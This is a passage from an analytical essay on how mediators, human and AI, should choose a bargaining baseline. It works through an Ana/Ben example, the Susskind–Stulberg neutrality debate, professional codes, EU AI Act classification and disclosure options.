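A rule that protects the weaker side can also make people careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as moral hazard, because people have more reason to gamble when they know that others may not take advantage of their weakness. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 and both have fallbacks of 20, but Ana can swap hers for a one-in-four chance of 70 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth only 17.5 on average. Under equal gains, it would lower her average share from 50 to 48.75,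 so she would decline. Under equal division with fallbacks as limits, she would get 50 if she lost and 70 if she won, which would raise her average share to 55 at Ben's expense.

### Contests over rights

Rights-corrected fallbacks remove the incentive to take the other party's property to get a better settlement. If Ben takes another of Ana's tools, worth 10 to either of them, an equal-gains split from the real fallbacks gives him 10 more. A mediator that credits the tool to Ana gives him nothing for it. He can still profit from finding new customers for his own business, since those earnings are his by right.

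But he can now also profit by disputing what belongs to whom. If the mediator thinks there is a probability *q* that the equipment is Ana's, and adjusts the starting payoffs in proportion, she gets

30 + 25*q*.

Raising *q* from 60% to 80% earns her 5 and costs Ben 5, so both have reason to pay for documents, witnesses and legal arguments.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of total arms. Suppose, similarly, that *q* equals Ana's share of the pair's total spending on evidence. Each would then spend 6.25. The mediator would put the probability at 50% and propose 42.5 for Ana and 57.5 for Ben. After their costs, Ana would have 36.25 and Ben 51.25. Even after paying to defend a false claim, Ben would have more than the 45 he would get if everyone knew the equipment was Ana's.

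Unlike guns, evidence can bring the mediator closer to the truth, so some of this spending may be useful. How much the parties spend depends on how easily spending can change the mediator's assessment. If Ana has an invoice in her name and the mediator gives it decisive weight, neither party gains much by spending more, and Ana gets close to 55.

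## What human mediators may do about an unfair bargain

Suppose Ana and Ben go to a human mediator, and Ana is about to accept 30. The mediator knows that the equipment is hers and that Ben would still gain if she held out for 50. Mediators have argued for decades about whether a mediator in this position should write up the deal, say something, or withdraw. The argument goes back to two articles in a 1981 issue of the *Vermont Law Review*, one by Lawrence Susskind, who taught urban planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a reply by Joseph Stulberg, a law-trained mediator.

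### Susskind's case for responsibility

Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, wrote that people judge a labour mediator successful if both sides are pleased with the agreement and it holds. He thought this test too narrow for disputes about dams and power plants, because the parties can agree on terms that harm neighbours, taxpayers or future generations, and an informal settlement can become a precedent for others in a similar position. He therefore argued that environmental mediators should be responsible for protecting people who are absent, for making agreements as fair and stable as possible, and for the precedents they set.

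Susskind describes a situation close to Ana's. A powerful party holds out for what it wants, and the others realise that they can accept a small gain or end up with nothing. Everyone signs, with "unequal degrees of enthusiasm". Susskind objects mostly because of what happens afterwards. The community learns from the deal that powerful groups may press their opponents into unfair terms, so weaker groups are less likely to negotiate next time.

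He suggests that a mediator should probably refuse a case if the parties' power is so unequal that they are unlikely to find terms acceptable to both. That wouldn't rule out Ana and Ben, who have plenty of terms they could both accept. Once talks begin, the mediator may have to build up a weaker party's ability to negotiate, and should probably withdraw if anyone seeks an agreement that would be unjust to another participant or to someone absent. Ana could benefit from help working out what Ben stands to lose, but a withdrawal might not help her, since she gets 0 if the talks collapse.

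Susskind tells the story of three mediations:

- **Snoqualmie.** After a destructive flood in 1959, farmers and townspeople in a valley near Seattle wanted a dam, while environmentalists feared that it would bring development. The governor, who had twice vetoed the dam, invited two mediators in 1974. They chose ten people to negotiate. That December the group agreed to a dam on a different fork of the river, in return for strict limits on building in the valley.
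- **Brayton Point.** The federal government wanted a large power plant in Massachusetts to burn coal instead of oil. The mediator, David O'Connor, worked with the company and its regulators for eleven months, and in March 1978 they agreed on pollution limits. The public had no seat in the negotiations, but could comment at separate hearings.
- **Foothills.** Denver's water board wanted a treatment plant and a dam in a canyon prized for its wildlife. Environmentalists and the federal Environmental Protection Agency objected. Congressman Tim Wirth settled the main terms with the board and two federal agencies before he brought in the environmentalists. The decisive meeting began at ten at night, and he kept it going until they agreed. The board got its dam. Its opponents got guaranteed minimum flows in the river, a stricter conservation programme, a citizens' advisory committee and their legal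 fees.

At Foothills, the stronger side also had a say in who mediated. The water board had turned down two earlier attempts at mediation by another member of Congress. It accepted Wirth, who had written in support of the project, because it assumed he would work to its benefit. Susskind credits Wirth's political weight with forcing concessions from parties who had insisted on winning everything, so the board may have misjudged him. But Ben, like the board, can reject a mediator, and he can ask for someone else if the one proposed is known for refusing to count other people's equipment.

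None of the mediators did what Susskind recommends. Denver's water users had no chance to choose a representative, although the deal could leave them short of water. The building limits at Snoqualmie would push development into other parts of the Seattle region, and burning coal at Brayton Point might worsen acid rain. The mediators intervened a great deal, but mainly to get terms that the negotiating parties would accept. The cases are good evidence that outsiders can lose from a mediated deal, but they can't show whether a mediator who defended those outsiders would have kept the parties talking.

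The deals also had trouble lasting. A new governor thwarted the Snoqualmie agreement. A judge refused to sign the Foothills settlement and questioned whether paying legal fees was lawful or ethical. The parties paid them anyway, and the deal was still holding a year later.

Susskind wanted to hold mediators to their duties by attaching them to courts or government agencies and writing their responsibilities into legislation. He had less faith in licensing, because disputes like Foothills need mediators with political standing, who won't submit to a professional association's rules. He also proposed public money so that disadvantaged groups could hire technical experts to represent them. This would strengthen the weaker side before anyone proposed terms, without asking the mediator to do it.

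### Stulberg's defence of neutrality

Stulberg, in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that a mediator who must secure a fair outcome is no longer a mediator. One practical reason he gives is that people tell a neutral mediator things they hide from each other, such as their real priorities and the trades they would accept. For example, a negotiating team may be stuck with a demand that only some of its members care about. It can admit this privately to the mediator, who can then argue in front of everyone for dropping the demand, so the team can give way without looking weak. If the mediator has the power to insist on a result, each side has to guard its words with the mediator as carefully as it does with its opponent.

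He thought Wirth's intervention may have led the parties to hide possible compromises from Wirth, or to trade away environmental goals for political favours. He also thought that if the deal needed Wirth's backing, it was only as secure as Wirth's career.

The argument from trust is weaker when both sides already know the awkward fact. Ana will bring up the equipment whether or not Ben does. But Ben may be the only one who knows that his other customers are unreliable and his fallback is closer to 30 than 40. He is unlikely to admit this to a mediator who is looking for reasons to give him less.

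Stulberg's deeper objection is about authority. The parties asked for help in reaching an agreement, so he asks "who authorized the mediator" to decide which agreement is best. To find the best use of a river, a mediator would have to forecast jobs, tax revenue and population, and weigh the values of everyone affected. He calls this an invitation to philosopher-kings. A mediator also can't speak for absent people without knowing who they are or what they want. But a neutral mediator can warn the parties about outsiders with the power to block the deal. That protects a well-funded campaign group but does little for the powerless groups Susskind had in mind.

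Stulberg adds that the same is true of other kinds of dispute. A wage settlement might limit public transport and so increase pollution from cars, but nobody expects a labour mediator to block it. Ana and Ben's dispute is simpler than either example, because a mediator can see that Ben is using someone else's equipment without forecasting population. The difficulty of the calculation is therefore a poor reason for a mediator to stay silent in their case, though the question about authority remains.

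One option is for the mediator to announce at the first meeting that she will help only with deals that meet a certain standard, and that she will otherwise leave and feel free to criticise the parties in public. Stulberg accepts this if the parties agree to it. He objects only to calling it mediation, because people need to know which service they are getting. His concession means that Ana and Ben could authorise a mediator to start from rights-corrected fallbacks, as long as Ben was willing.

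A neutral mediator in Stulberg's sense can still press the parties hard. In Stulberg's main example, the mediator does this without ever saying that either side is right. A union wants five more days of holiday, and an employer wants longer hours. The mediator tells the union in private that 21 of its 33 members already get 33 days off in a work year of 240 days, and that the employer will concede very little. He suggests that the union ask instead for the day after Thanksgiving off, with the hours made up later. He then asks the employer why it is resisting a request that would not reduce working time.

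This method can produce a deal that reflects the parties' leverage. Stulberg says the mediator should go by what seems attainable, and should make a party that clings to a hopeless demand reassess how much power it has. The mediator would therefore remind Ana that Ben can leave with 40, and remind Ben that refusing an even split would leave him 10 worse off. If the mediator gives both warnings equally firmly, Ana may get more than 30. But if Ben is more stubborn than Ana, what seems attainable will shift in his favour.

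Stulberg also considers an employer and a union that agree to discriminate by race in hiring. He says the mediator should ask them whether the policy is legal, whether they would accept the principle behind it as a rule for everyone, whether their members and the authorities will tolerate it, and whether it serves their interests. If they still want the policy, the mediator can withdraw. But he says withdrawing is a personal moral choice, like that of a soldier who receives an order to commit an atrocity, and has nothing to do with the duties of a mediator.

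Susskind and Stulberg therefore both accept that a mediator may withdraw over an unjust deal. For Susskind, concern for justice is part of the job, so the parties and the public can hold a mediator to it. If it is a matter of conscience, as Stulberg says, Ana's protection depends on the individual mediator.

### Thirty years later

The two men debated the question again at Marquette University Law School in September 2011. Mayer (2012), a mediator who sat on the panel with them, reports in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality* that they held much the same positions as in 1981. He thought both misdescribed the job, because mediators have too little power to guarantee a fair result and too much influence to be neutral about it. For example, they help one side whether they stop a person from dominating the conversation or let it happen.

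Mayer gives other examples of how hard neutrality is. A mediator who gets many cases from a large law firm risks losing more work by annoying it than by annoying a small firm. Mediators who like one party may also try so hard to be fair to the other that they do the person they like a disservice. He concludes that neutrality makes most sense as an aspiration. He also doubts that clients are paying for neutrality, since they mostly want help with a difficult negotiation.

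These observations undermine the idea that a careful mediator can leave Ana and Ben's power exactly as it was. But they don't show that the mediator should steer toward 50 or 55, because a mediator who can't avoid influencing the result still needs a reason to push it in a particular direction.

Stulberg (2012), in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, answered his critics by separating neutrality from impartiality. An impartial mediator treats everyone in the same position by the same rules. A neutral mediator also has no stake in what the outcome should be. In his example, a tenant has withheld two months' rent because the landlord painted her flat white when she had asked for dark blue. In most American jurisdictions she would lose in court. A mediator who tells the tenant she must pay is impartial, because the mediator would say the same to any tenant and would be just as firm with a landlord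 who had failed to provide heating. But the mediator isn't neutral, and may miss a deal in which the tenant paints the walls blue, pays to have them repainted before she leaves, and owes nothing for the two months.

Stulberg objects to impartiality on the ground that the rules may be unfair, and applying them evenly doesn't make them fairer. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the law settles what is just. It helps Ana less, because here the law favours her, the weaker party. If the mediator treats her ownership as one consideration among many, she loses some of the little leverage she has.

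However, he allows the mediator to raise the point. A neutral mediator may ask a divorcing father why the official child-support guidelines shouldn't govern what he pays, as long as the parties decide how much the guidelines matter. By the same reasoning, the mediator could ask Ben why refusing to return Ana's equipment should earn him more from a deal. Ben can dismiss the question, but he has to do it in front of someone he is about to work with.

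Another of Stulberg's cases shows how much he would leave to the parties. A man who is in the United States illegally shouts racist insults at a famous athlete in a nightclub. The athlete hits the man, who sues. In mediation, they could agree that the athlete will pay the man, who will leave the country. With the victim gone, the prosecutor might bring only a minor charge. Stulberg calls this outcome "perfectly acceptable and creative". Someone with Susskind's concerns would point out that the public has an interest in how assaults are prosecuted, and that nobody in the mediation represents that interest.

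Stulberg borrows a distinction from Rawls to explain how a process can be just when nobody fixes the right result beforehand. If one child cuts a cake and the other chooses first, the procedure is good because it leads to equal slices, which people already considered fair. In *pure procedural justice*, there is no separate test of the result, which is fair because the procedure was fair. If mediation worked like this, 30 for Ana would be fair whenever the discussion was fair. But Rawls thought a procedure could make its result fair only against a background of just institutions, and Ben has broken the rules on property by keeping Ana's equipment.

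### Waldman's three models

The legal scholar Ellen Waldman thought that mediators were arguing about different activities. *Identifying the Role of Social Norms in Mediation* (Waldman, 1997) divides mediation into three models according to what the mediator does with social norms, which here include legal rules as well as shared standards of conduct.

| Model | Who supplies the norms | What the mediator may do when Ana is about to accept 30 |
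| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm-generating | The parties | Ask both what they consider fair, and write up 30 if that satisfies them |
| Norm-educating | The mediator explains them, and the parties may ignore them | Explain that the equipment is legally Ana's, then let her accept 30 anyway |
| Norm-advocating | The mediator insists on them | Refuse to help with a deal that ignores her ownership |

A post on the Kluwer Mediation Blog summarises which disputes suit each model of mediation. Waldman's typical example of norm-educating mediation is divorce. She finds norm-advocating mediation in disputes about medical ethics, the environment, zoning and discrimination. The post's own examples of the norm-generating model are neighbours who agree that music should stop at ten, and two colleagues who don't get along. That model is riskier when one party can coerce the other, or when the parties might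 bargain away a legal protection that people fought hard to win.

The second model helps Ana if she is about to accept 30 because she doesn't know her rights, but not if she knows them and can't afford to sue. The third wouldn't necessarily get her 55, since owning the equipment doesn't entitle her to that much. The law also normally lets owners give up a claim as part of a settlement. A mediator who insisted on the law might therefore be satisfied with 30 if the agreement specified what would happen to the equipment and Ana understood what she was giving up. Insisting on a norm changes more in a discrimination case, because an employer and a union can't make a discriminatory hiring policy legal by agreeing to it.

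The Kluwer Mediation Blog post suggests asking clients which approach they would like. This is more honest than choosing for them without telling them, and it would answer Stulberg's worry that people don't know what service they are getting. But Ben will probably want the first model and Ana the third. If both have to agree, the person who can more easily do without a mediator has more say in which kind they get.

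In mediation about a patient's treatment, according to Relias Media's *Mediation offers strategy for ethical conflicts*, the hospital generally employs the mediator, who enforces norms and makes sure any resolution stays within good medical practice. The parties can't decide to leave the matter unresolved. The mediator works with the same doctors repeatedly but may meet a family only once. *Conflict Resolution in the Clinical Setting* (2015) calls the role a "curious amalgam" of a consultant who recommends and a mediator who helps people agree, and finds the combination problematic. A family might reasonably wonder whether the mediator is insisting on medical standards or on what suits the hospital.

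### Professional codes and mandates

The American *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) take neither side's position in full. They require mediators to be impartial but do not require them to be neutral, an omission that Stulberg regrets. A mediator who routinely explains property rights to everyone could therefore explain them to Ana. The standards also protect *self-determination*, the parties' free and informed choice about the process and the outcome, so a mediator may not force 55 on Ben or rush Ana into 30. A mediator who can no longer be impartial must withdraw, but unfair terms are not a separate ground for withdrawal. A mediator who thinks that somebody's conduct is undermining the standards must act, if necessary by ending the mediation.

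Family mediators have a wider duty. Under the 2000 American standards for family and divorce mediation, they should consider stopping if the couple are about to make an agreement that the mediator reasonably believes is *unconscionable*, which roughly means so one-sided that a court might refuse to enforce it. An agreement can be quite unfair without meeting this test. One in which a wife gave up nearly everything would probably meet it, but one that gave one side 30 out of 100 might not.

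In peace talks, an organisation can limit what its mediators may endorse before they meet the parties. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) distinguishes impartiality from neutrality much as Stulberg does, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Under the guidance, UN mediators should treat the parties even-handedly while upholding certain universal principles. They can't endorse a peace agreement that grants an amnesty for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or gross violations of human rights.

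This partly answers the question of who authorised the mediator. The limit comes from the organisation that sent the mediator, applies to every conflict, and is public before the talks start, so an army commander can't complain that the mediator invented it to help the rebels. It also covers people who aren't in the talks, such as the victims of a massacre. But a ban on amnesties doesn't determine how to divide land or government seats, and the stronger army may still get most of both. Similarly, a rule against profiting from wrongly kept property would remove the 25 from Ben's starting point but leave open how to share the surplus.

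A mandate is also only as strong as whoever backs it. At Snoqualmie, the mediators' authority came from the governor, and the agreement ran into trouble after he left office. The UN can refuse to endorse an amnesty, but it can't stop two armed groups from signing one.

The same is true of a mediator who refuses to be part of Ana and Ben's deal. If a bank won't lend to the business without a mediated agreement, the mediator's threat to leave might persuade Ben to offer more than 30. But if Ben is just as happy to bargain with Ana without a mediator, he loses nothing when the mediator leaves.

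## Who may set the baseline for an AI mediator

The main difficulty with letting the parties choose the baseline is that Ben can do without a mediator, so before mediation begins he can turn down any mediator whose starting point would cost him money. Otherwise Ana and Ben are the obvious people to choose it, because they know their own dispute and will have to live with the deal. If they agree on a baseline before seeing any proposals, neither can complain later that the mediator imposed one.

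### Letting the parties choose

Suppose an AI mediator lets Ana and Ben choose whether to start from their real fallbacks, equal division or the rights-corrected fallbacks. They can work out that Ana would get 30, 50 or 55 respectively, so choosing a baseline amounts to choosing a split, and Ben has the same leverage over both. If Ana gets 0 and Ben gets 40 unless they agree on a baseline, Nash's formula selects the real fallbacks, which again give Ana 30 and Ben 70. The mediator could tell them to choose as equals, but it would then be making the choice for them.

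The strength of Ben's refusal depends on how well he would do without the mediator. Suppose he and Ana would otherwise haggle, and she would lose 10 in the process and he would lose 2.

| Haggling would lead to | After costs, Ana and Ben have | Baseline they would both accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 and 70 | 20 and 68 | Real fallbacks |
| 50 and 50 | 40 and 48 | Equal division |

The outside option principle points to the second row if Ben can collect his 40 only by walking away. Ana could then refuse to start from the real fallbacks, because that would give her 30 instead of the 40 she would get by haggling. Ben could still refuse to start from the rights-corrected fallbacks, because that would give him 45 instead of 48.

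Ana and Ben might do better to choose the baseline when they first go into business, before they know who will have the better alternative. If each is equally likely to have it, the real fallbacks and equal division would both give each of them 50 on average, so neither has a reason to hold out for either baseline.

Ana and Ben would also have good reason to agree that neither may profit from keeping the other's property. Each would be as likely to lose equipment as to take it, so on average neither would lose by the rule, and both could spend less on guarding against the other. Ben will resist rights-corrected fallbacks now that he has Ana's equipment, but he might have welcomed them on the first day.

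But people can often guess who will be stronger. If Ben thinks he has an 80% chance of having the better alternative, he expects 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 from the real fallbacks, and he will want something in return for giving that up. A company that signs thousands of contracts knows it will usually be the stronger side, while a new employee signs one and may never read the clause on mediation.

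Some contracts name an AI mediator in advance. LawNext reports that Dyspute.ai, a New Hampshire company, has made its AI mediator, Adri, the default in 9to5 Docs' legal agreements for startups. If Adri can't settle a dispute, it goes to arbitration with another company, New Era ADR. The clause therefore changes each side's fallback to the award it expects from an arbitrator, minus the cost of getting it. If Adri started from these real fallbacks, the side that could better afford arbitration would benefit. People who sign such an agreement choose a mediator, which isn't the same as choosing its baseline.

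An early choice of baseline also binds only the mediator. If Ben's fallback later rises to 60, he will refuse an even split regardless of what he signed. If it stays at 40, he can still tell Ana that he will leave unless they drop the clause. But the clause puts her in a better position to refuse, because the mediator will keep proposing 50 each and Ben would lose 10 by leaving.

### Courts and legislation

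A court can take away Ben's veto over the baseline. If Ana sues for her equipment and the judge refers the case to a mediator that starts from legal rights, Ben can refuse the terms but not the starting point. A legislature could require every AI mediator on the market to start from legal rights, so that he couldn't shop around for a more favourable one. Legislators and judges are also more accountable than a software company.

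But courts also want to avoid trials. In Cara's dispute over an unpaid bill of 50, a mediator that starts from the real fallbacks proposes 27 when the customer has a staff lawyer, which both sides prefer to a trial. A mediator that starts from the full debt proposes 50, and the customer refuses because a trial would cost only 39 on average. A court that judged its mediator by the number of cases settled would therefore prefer 27, even though it would award Cara 50 if she proved her claim.

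Legislators have so far left the choice of baseline open. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law now in force, puts extra duties on systems with "high-risk" uses. These include helping courts to interpret facts and law, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which covers both arbitration and mediation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), an ADR system is high-risk only if it meets two conditions:

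- An ADR body uses it in proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.
- Its purpose is to help that body research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts.

The draft says that a procedure ending in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation has no such legal effects, so an AI mediator for Ana and Ben would normally fall outside the high-risk rules. If a contract required mediation and then arbitration, an AI tool that helped the arbitrator could be high-risk while the AI mediator was not, even if most disputes ended in mediation.

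The line isn't always clear. EU law lets the parties to a mediated agreement have a court make it enforceable, which gives it the same effect as a judgment. The European Commission says that whether an outcome has legal effects depends on national law and the individual case. It adds that an outcome can qualify even if it binds only one side, as in complaints schemes whose decisions bind the trader but not the customer. A company that sells its mediator directly to the two sides might also argue that it isn't an ADR body.

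The draft isn't binding, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date of the duties for this group of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

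Consumers will get some protection from a separate EU directive on alternative dispute resolution (ADR), adopted in December 2025. ADR bodies that use automated means to decide a dispute's outcome will have to tell the parties, who can ask for a human to review the result. National laws must apply the directive from 20 September 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*. A human reviewer might catch a factual mistake, such as the wrong owner for a piece of equipment, but one who also started from the parties' real fallbacks would find nothing wrong with 30 and 70.

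The Commission's draft doesn't mention the reference point in its discussion of ADR. It says the high-risk category is meant to deal with bias, errors and opacity. A mediator that gave Ben the benefit of Ana's equipment could do so without factual or arithmetic errors, so only the concern about opacity clearly applies.

### Guidance from mediation bodies

The International Bar Association (IBA) published its *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* in June 2025. Mc Laughin (2026), in slides for a United Nations panel on trade law, calls them the first dedicated instrument for AI in mediation and notes that they are voluntary. The IBA says they cover systems that generate content, but not systems that operate on fixed rules. A program that applied Nash's formula to numbers typed in by Ana and Ben might therefore fall outside them, while a chatbot that proposed the same 30 and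 70 would be covered. The IBA's outline of the guidelines lists suggested uses, safeguards and a sample statement for disclosing the use of AI, but doesn't mention the starting point for proposals.

*Prompt Engineering for Mediators* (2026), a guide the Singapore Mediation Centre wrote with Microsoft and the Singapore Academy of Law, suggests that human mediators use AI to identify the parties' alternatives to a settlement and "objective criteria to evaluate legitimacy". A mediator would need the alternatives to measure gains from the parties' real fallbacks, and the criteria to measure them from a normative baseline. The guide doesn't say which of these starting points a mediator should use.

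It does tell mediators not to ask AI what settlement is "fair". One of its sample prompts instead asks for at least ten options, without ranking them or commenting on their fairness. This approach works when a human mediator decides which options to raise. An AI mediator that proposes terms itself has to rank the possibilities, so it can't leave the question of fairness to someone else.

*AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a Canadian mediator's column in Slaw, classes analyzing BATNAs and drafting settlement proposals as high-risk uses of AI. This classification is the columnist's own, not the IBA's. The column recommends asking what assumptions are built into an AI system's analysis, which would reveal the baseline if the mediator knew to ask about it.

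According to Slaw's *AI and ADR Neutrals* (2026), there is more guidance on AI for arbitration than for mediation, and the guidance for both deals more with responsible use than with disclosure. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) aims to protect the integrity of the process, the parties' procedural rights and the enforceability of the result. Arbitrators need less guidance on the baseline because they normally decide what the law or a contract requires.

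### The developer's default

If neither the parties nor the law chooses a baseline, the developer has to. This isn't necessarily bad. A developer can test several baselines on thousands of invented disputes, which Ana and Ben can't do, and most people would rather have a sensible default than learn bargaining theory. Users who dislike the result can switch to another mediator, but Ana can do so only if Ben agrees to switch too.

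Developers may also choose a goal for reasons unrelated to fairness. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose mediating people's choice of which AI agents will act for them, before those agents begin to bargain. They mostly measure success by the total payoff, and say in a footnote that they do this "for simplicity". That is reasonable in a paper meant to introduce an idea, but a product built the same way would impose a goal on its users because it was convenient.

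In their example, two sides each choose an expensive or a cheap AI model to bargain over a contract. The second side can also give its model a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the bargaining more efficient but shifts power toward that side. If nobody intervenes, both choose the cheap model and the second side uses the tool. A mediator could ban the tool, or ban it and require the expensive models.

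| What the mediator does | First side gets | Second side gets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Bans the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Bans the tool and requires expensive models | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

Banning the tool gives the highest total, but leaves the second side slightly worse off than if the mediator had done nothing. Madmon and Tennenholtz say that a mediator could pursue other goals, such as a small difference between the two payoffs or a large product of them. The mediator would minimize the difference by doing nothing. It would maximize the product by banning the tool if it measures both payoffs from zero. If it instead measures each side's gain over what that side would get without the mediator, only the option in the last row benefits both, so Nash's solution selects it.

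A developer can set the zero point through what looks like a routine mathematical step, without considering whether Ben deserves more than Ana. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest adjusting the payoffs so that none is negative before using their product as a goal. If a developer does this by adding the same amount to all of Ana's and Ben's payoffs, without subtracting their fallbacks, the product is largest at 50 each. If the developer subtracts the fallbacks, it is largest at 30 for Ana and 70 for Ben.

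Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider the objection that mediation may take away some of a dominant party's advantage. They suggest that a mediator could require every change to benefit everyone. But if Ana and Ben would settle on 30 and 70 without help, this requirement rules out every other division of the 100 and so protects the advantage Ben already has.

A developer's choice also affects far more people than a human mediator's. Suppose an AI mediator settles 10,000 disputes a year, each over $10,000 and with one side as strong as Ben. Starting from the real fallbacks instead of equal division moves $2,000 per dispute, or $20 million a year, to the stronger sides. Human mediators disagree, so people who are weak in one dispute may get a more sympathetic mediator in the next. But a company that discovers a bad default can correct it for everyone at once.

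A developer could have the mediator choose its baseline at random. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends some randomness in algorithmic decisions. A mediator could use the rights-corrected fallbacks with a 60% chance and the real ones with a 40% chance, so that Ana would get 45 on average. This would keep one doubtful baseline from deciding every case, but it would be hard to tell someone who got 30 that she had lost a draw.

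### What users can see

A human mediator who suggests 30 and 70 is plainly offering an opinion. The Slaw column warns that a machine's compromise can seem neutral because no person came up with it, and that a settlement range can look as if it came from data. A precise figure such as $6,850 may make people less likely to ask what the system was measuring. Sullivan, Shack and Henry report in *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* that mediators already use AI assistants to generate settlement proposals, so the same risk can arise with a human in the room.

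People don't always trust a computed number, though. In a mediation described in the Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*, the two sides preferred to negotiate a deal themselves rather than leave it to ChatGPT. They waited until they had signed to ask what it had recommended, and were still satisfied with their own terms.

Users can learn a lot about Adri without learning its baseline. According to LawNext, the service interviews both sides by chat, lets them exchange summaries of the dispute, and then makes the first proposal so that neither side has to. It can make up to 15 proposals over seven days. Users can tell Adri in confidence why they rejected a proposal, and the service makes clear which information the other side will see. It costs $299, and its founder, Renee Jackson, considers it best suited to disputes under $25,000. LawNext's account doesn't mention the parties' fallbacks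 or any other starting point.

The company has told Adri not to consider demographic or socioeconomic information about users. This could keep out prejudice, but its effect on leverage is harder to predict. If Cara says she can't afford to sue, Adri might ignore her lack of money and treat her claim as worth more than it is to her in practice. Ben's offer from another customer isn't obviously socioeconomic information, so Adri could still count it. If Ben keeps saying in his private explanations for rejecting proposals that he can do better elsewhere, and Adri adjusts each new proposal accordingly, the proposals could also drift from an even split towards 30 and 70.

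Other services disclose more. A sample screen from amica shows its legal standard, and the founder of Mediator.ai has publicly explained his use of Nash's solution.

Some companies may not know what baseline their mediator uses. Developers often train language models on the judgments of annotators, who compare two answers using general principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion (2025)* argues that annotators have too much unscrutinised discretion when those principles conflict. If some annotators care most about property and others about consent, the model may have a tendency that nobody chose. Asking the model to explain a proposal may not reveal this tendency, because it can give a plausible reason that had little to do with the result.

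A company or regulator can have an AI mediator hear Ana and Ben's case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first hearing. It can repeat this as often as it likes, and could do so for every new version. In this respect an AI mediator is easier to examine than a human one, who can't be made to forget the case.

### A public procedure

If neither the developer nor the stronger party should choose the baseline, the people whom AI mediators will affect could choose it together. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives a general argument for this kind of approach. He thinks that because people disagree about morality, the task is to find fair principles for AI that they can still endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral principles.

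In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that two common goals for AI systems, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties. In mediation, for example, Ana intends to get 55 and Ben intends to get 70, and a proposal can't be equally helpful to both aims.

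Their deeper objection is that these goals give too little weight to justifying an AI system's conduct to the people it affects. They argue that AI systems should follow principles produced by fair processes. For mediators, a panel of employers, employees, tenants, landlords and small traders could set default baselines for different kinds of dispute, perhaps equal division for business partners and legal entitlements for unpaid bills. Ben could argue his case, but he couldn't veto the result just because his business was doing well.

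The argument is strongest where an AI mediator is in effect part of a public service. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that in some contexts AI systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. A mediator that every small-claims court used would be a good candidate for these requirements. The argument is weaker when two large companies hire a mediator and have their lawyers present.

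A public procedure might still fail to produce an answer. Suppose a panel has three equal groups with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defers to the parties' actual positions | Real fallbacks | Equal division | Rights-corrected fallbacks |
| Cares most about equality | Equal division | Rights-corrected fallbacks | Real fallbacks |
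| Cares most about ownership | Rights-corrected fallbacks | Real fallbacks | Equal division |

Two-thirds of the panel prefer the real fallbacks to equal division, two-thirds prefer equal division to the rights-corrected fallbacks, and two-thirds prefer the rights-corrected fallbacks to the real ones. Whichever baseline is left out of the first vote wins the second, so whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result.

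Even a clear majority may not have the authority to settle a moral question for everyone. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that where people reasonably disagree, crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on a written set of principles all fail to give morally controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy. A public survey about Ana and Ben would face this objection. A panel that heard arguments and gave reasons would have a better reply, but it would still need some claim to speak for people who took no part, including users in other countries.

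### Disclosure

A company could tell users what baseline its mediator uses. For Ana and Ben, the notice might read: "This service starts from what each of you would get without a deal. It does not assess whether you are entitled to it." Ana would then know to raise the issue of her equipment elsewhere, and neither would mistake 30 and 70 for a neutral calculation. The Singapore Mediation Centre's model notice covers confidentiality and possible errors and biases, but a mediator could easily add two sentences like these.

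Disclosure alone does not reduce leverage, because Ben can read the notice too and may refuse a service that promises to correct for rights. A short notice also doesn't specify exactly what the system will do. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine how to apply them to a particular case. A mediator that promised to respect property could give Ana 55 by assuming that Ben returns the equipment, 65 by also crediting her with the 10 he earned from it last year, or 40 by charging him rent for it instead.

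Users would learn more from test results. Mc Laughin lists independent accuracy tests, with results published like a food label, among the options for regulating AI mediation. A similar label could show how a mediator's proposals change when the facts of a case change. Two changes to Ana and Ben's case are enough to distinguish the three baselines, if the total stays at 100.

| Change to the case | Real fallbacks | Equal division | Rights-corrected fallbacks |
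| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben's own business earns 10 less | Ana gets 5 more | No change | Ana gets 5 more |
| Ben turns out to own the equipment | No change | No change | Ana gets 25 less |

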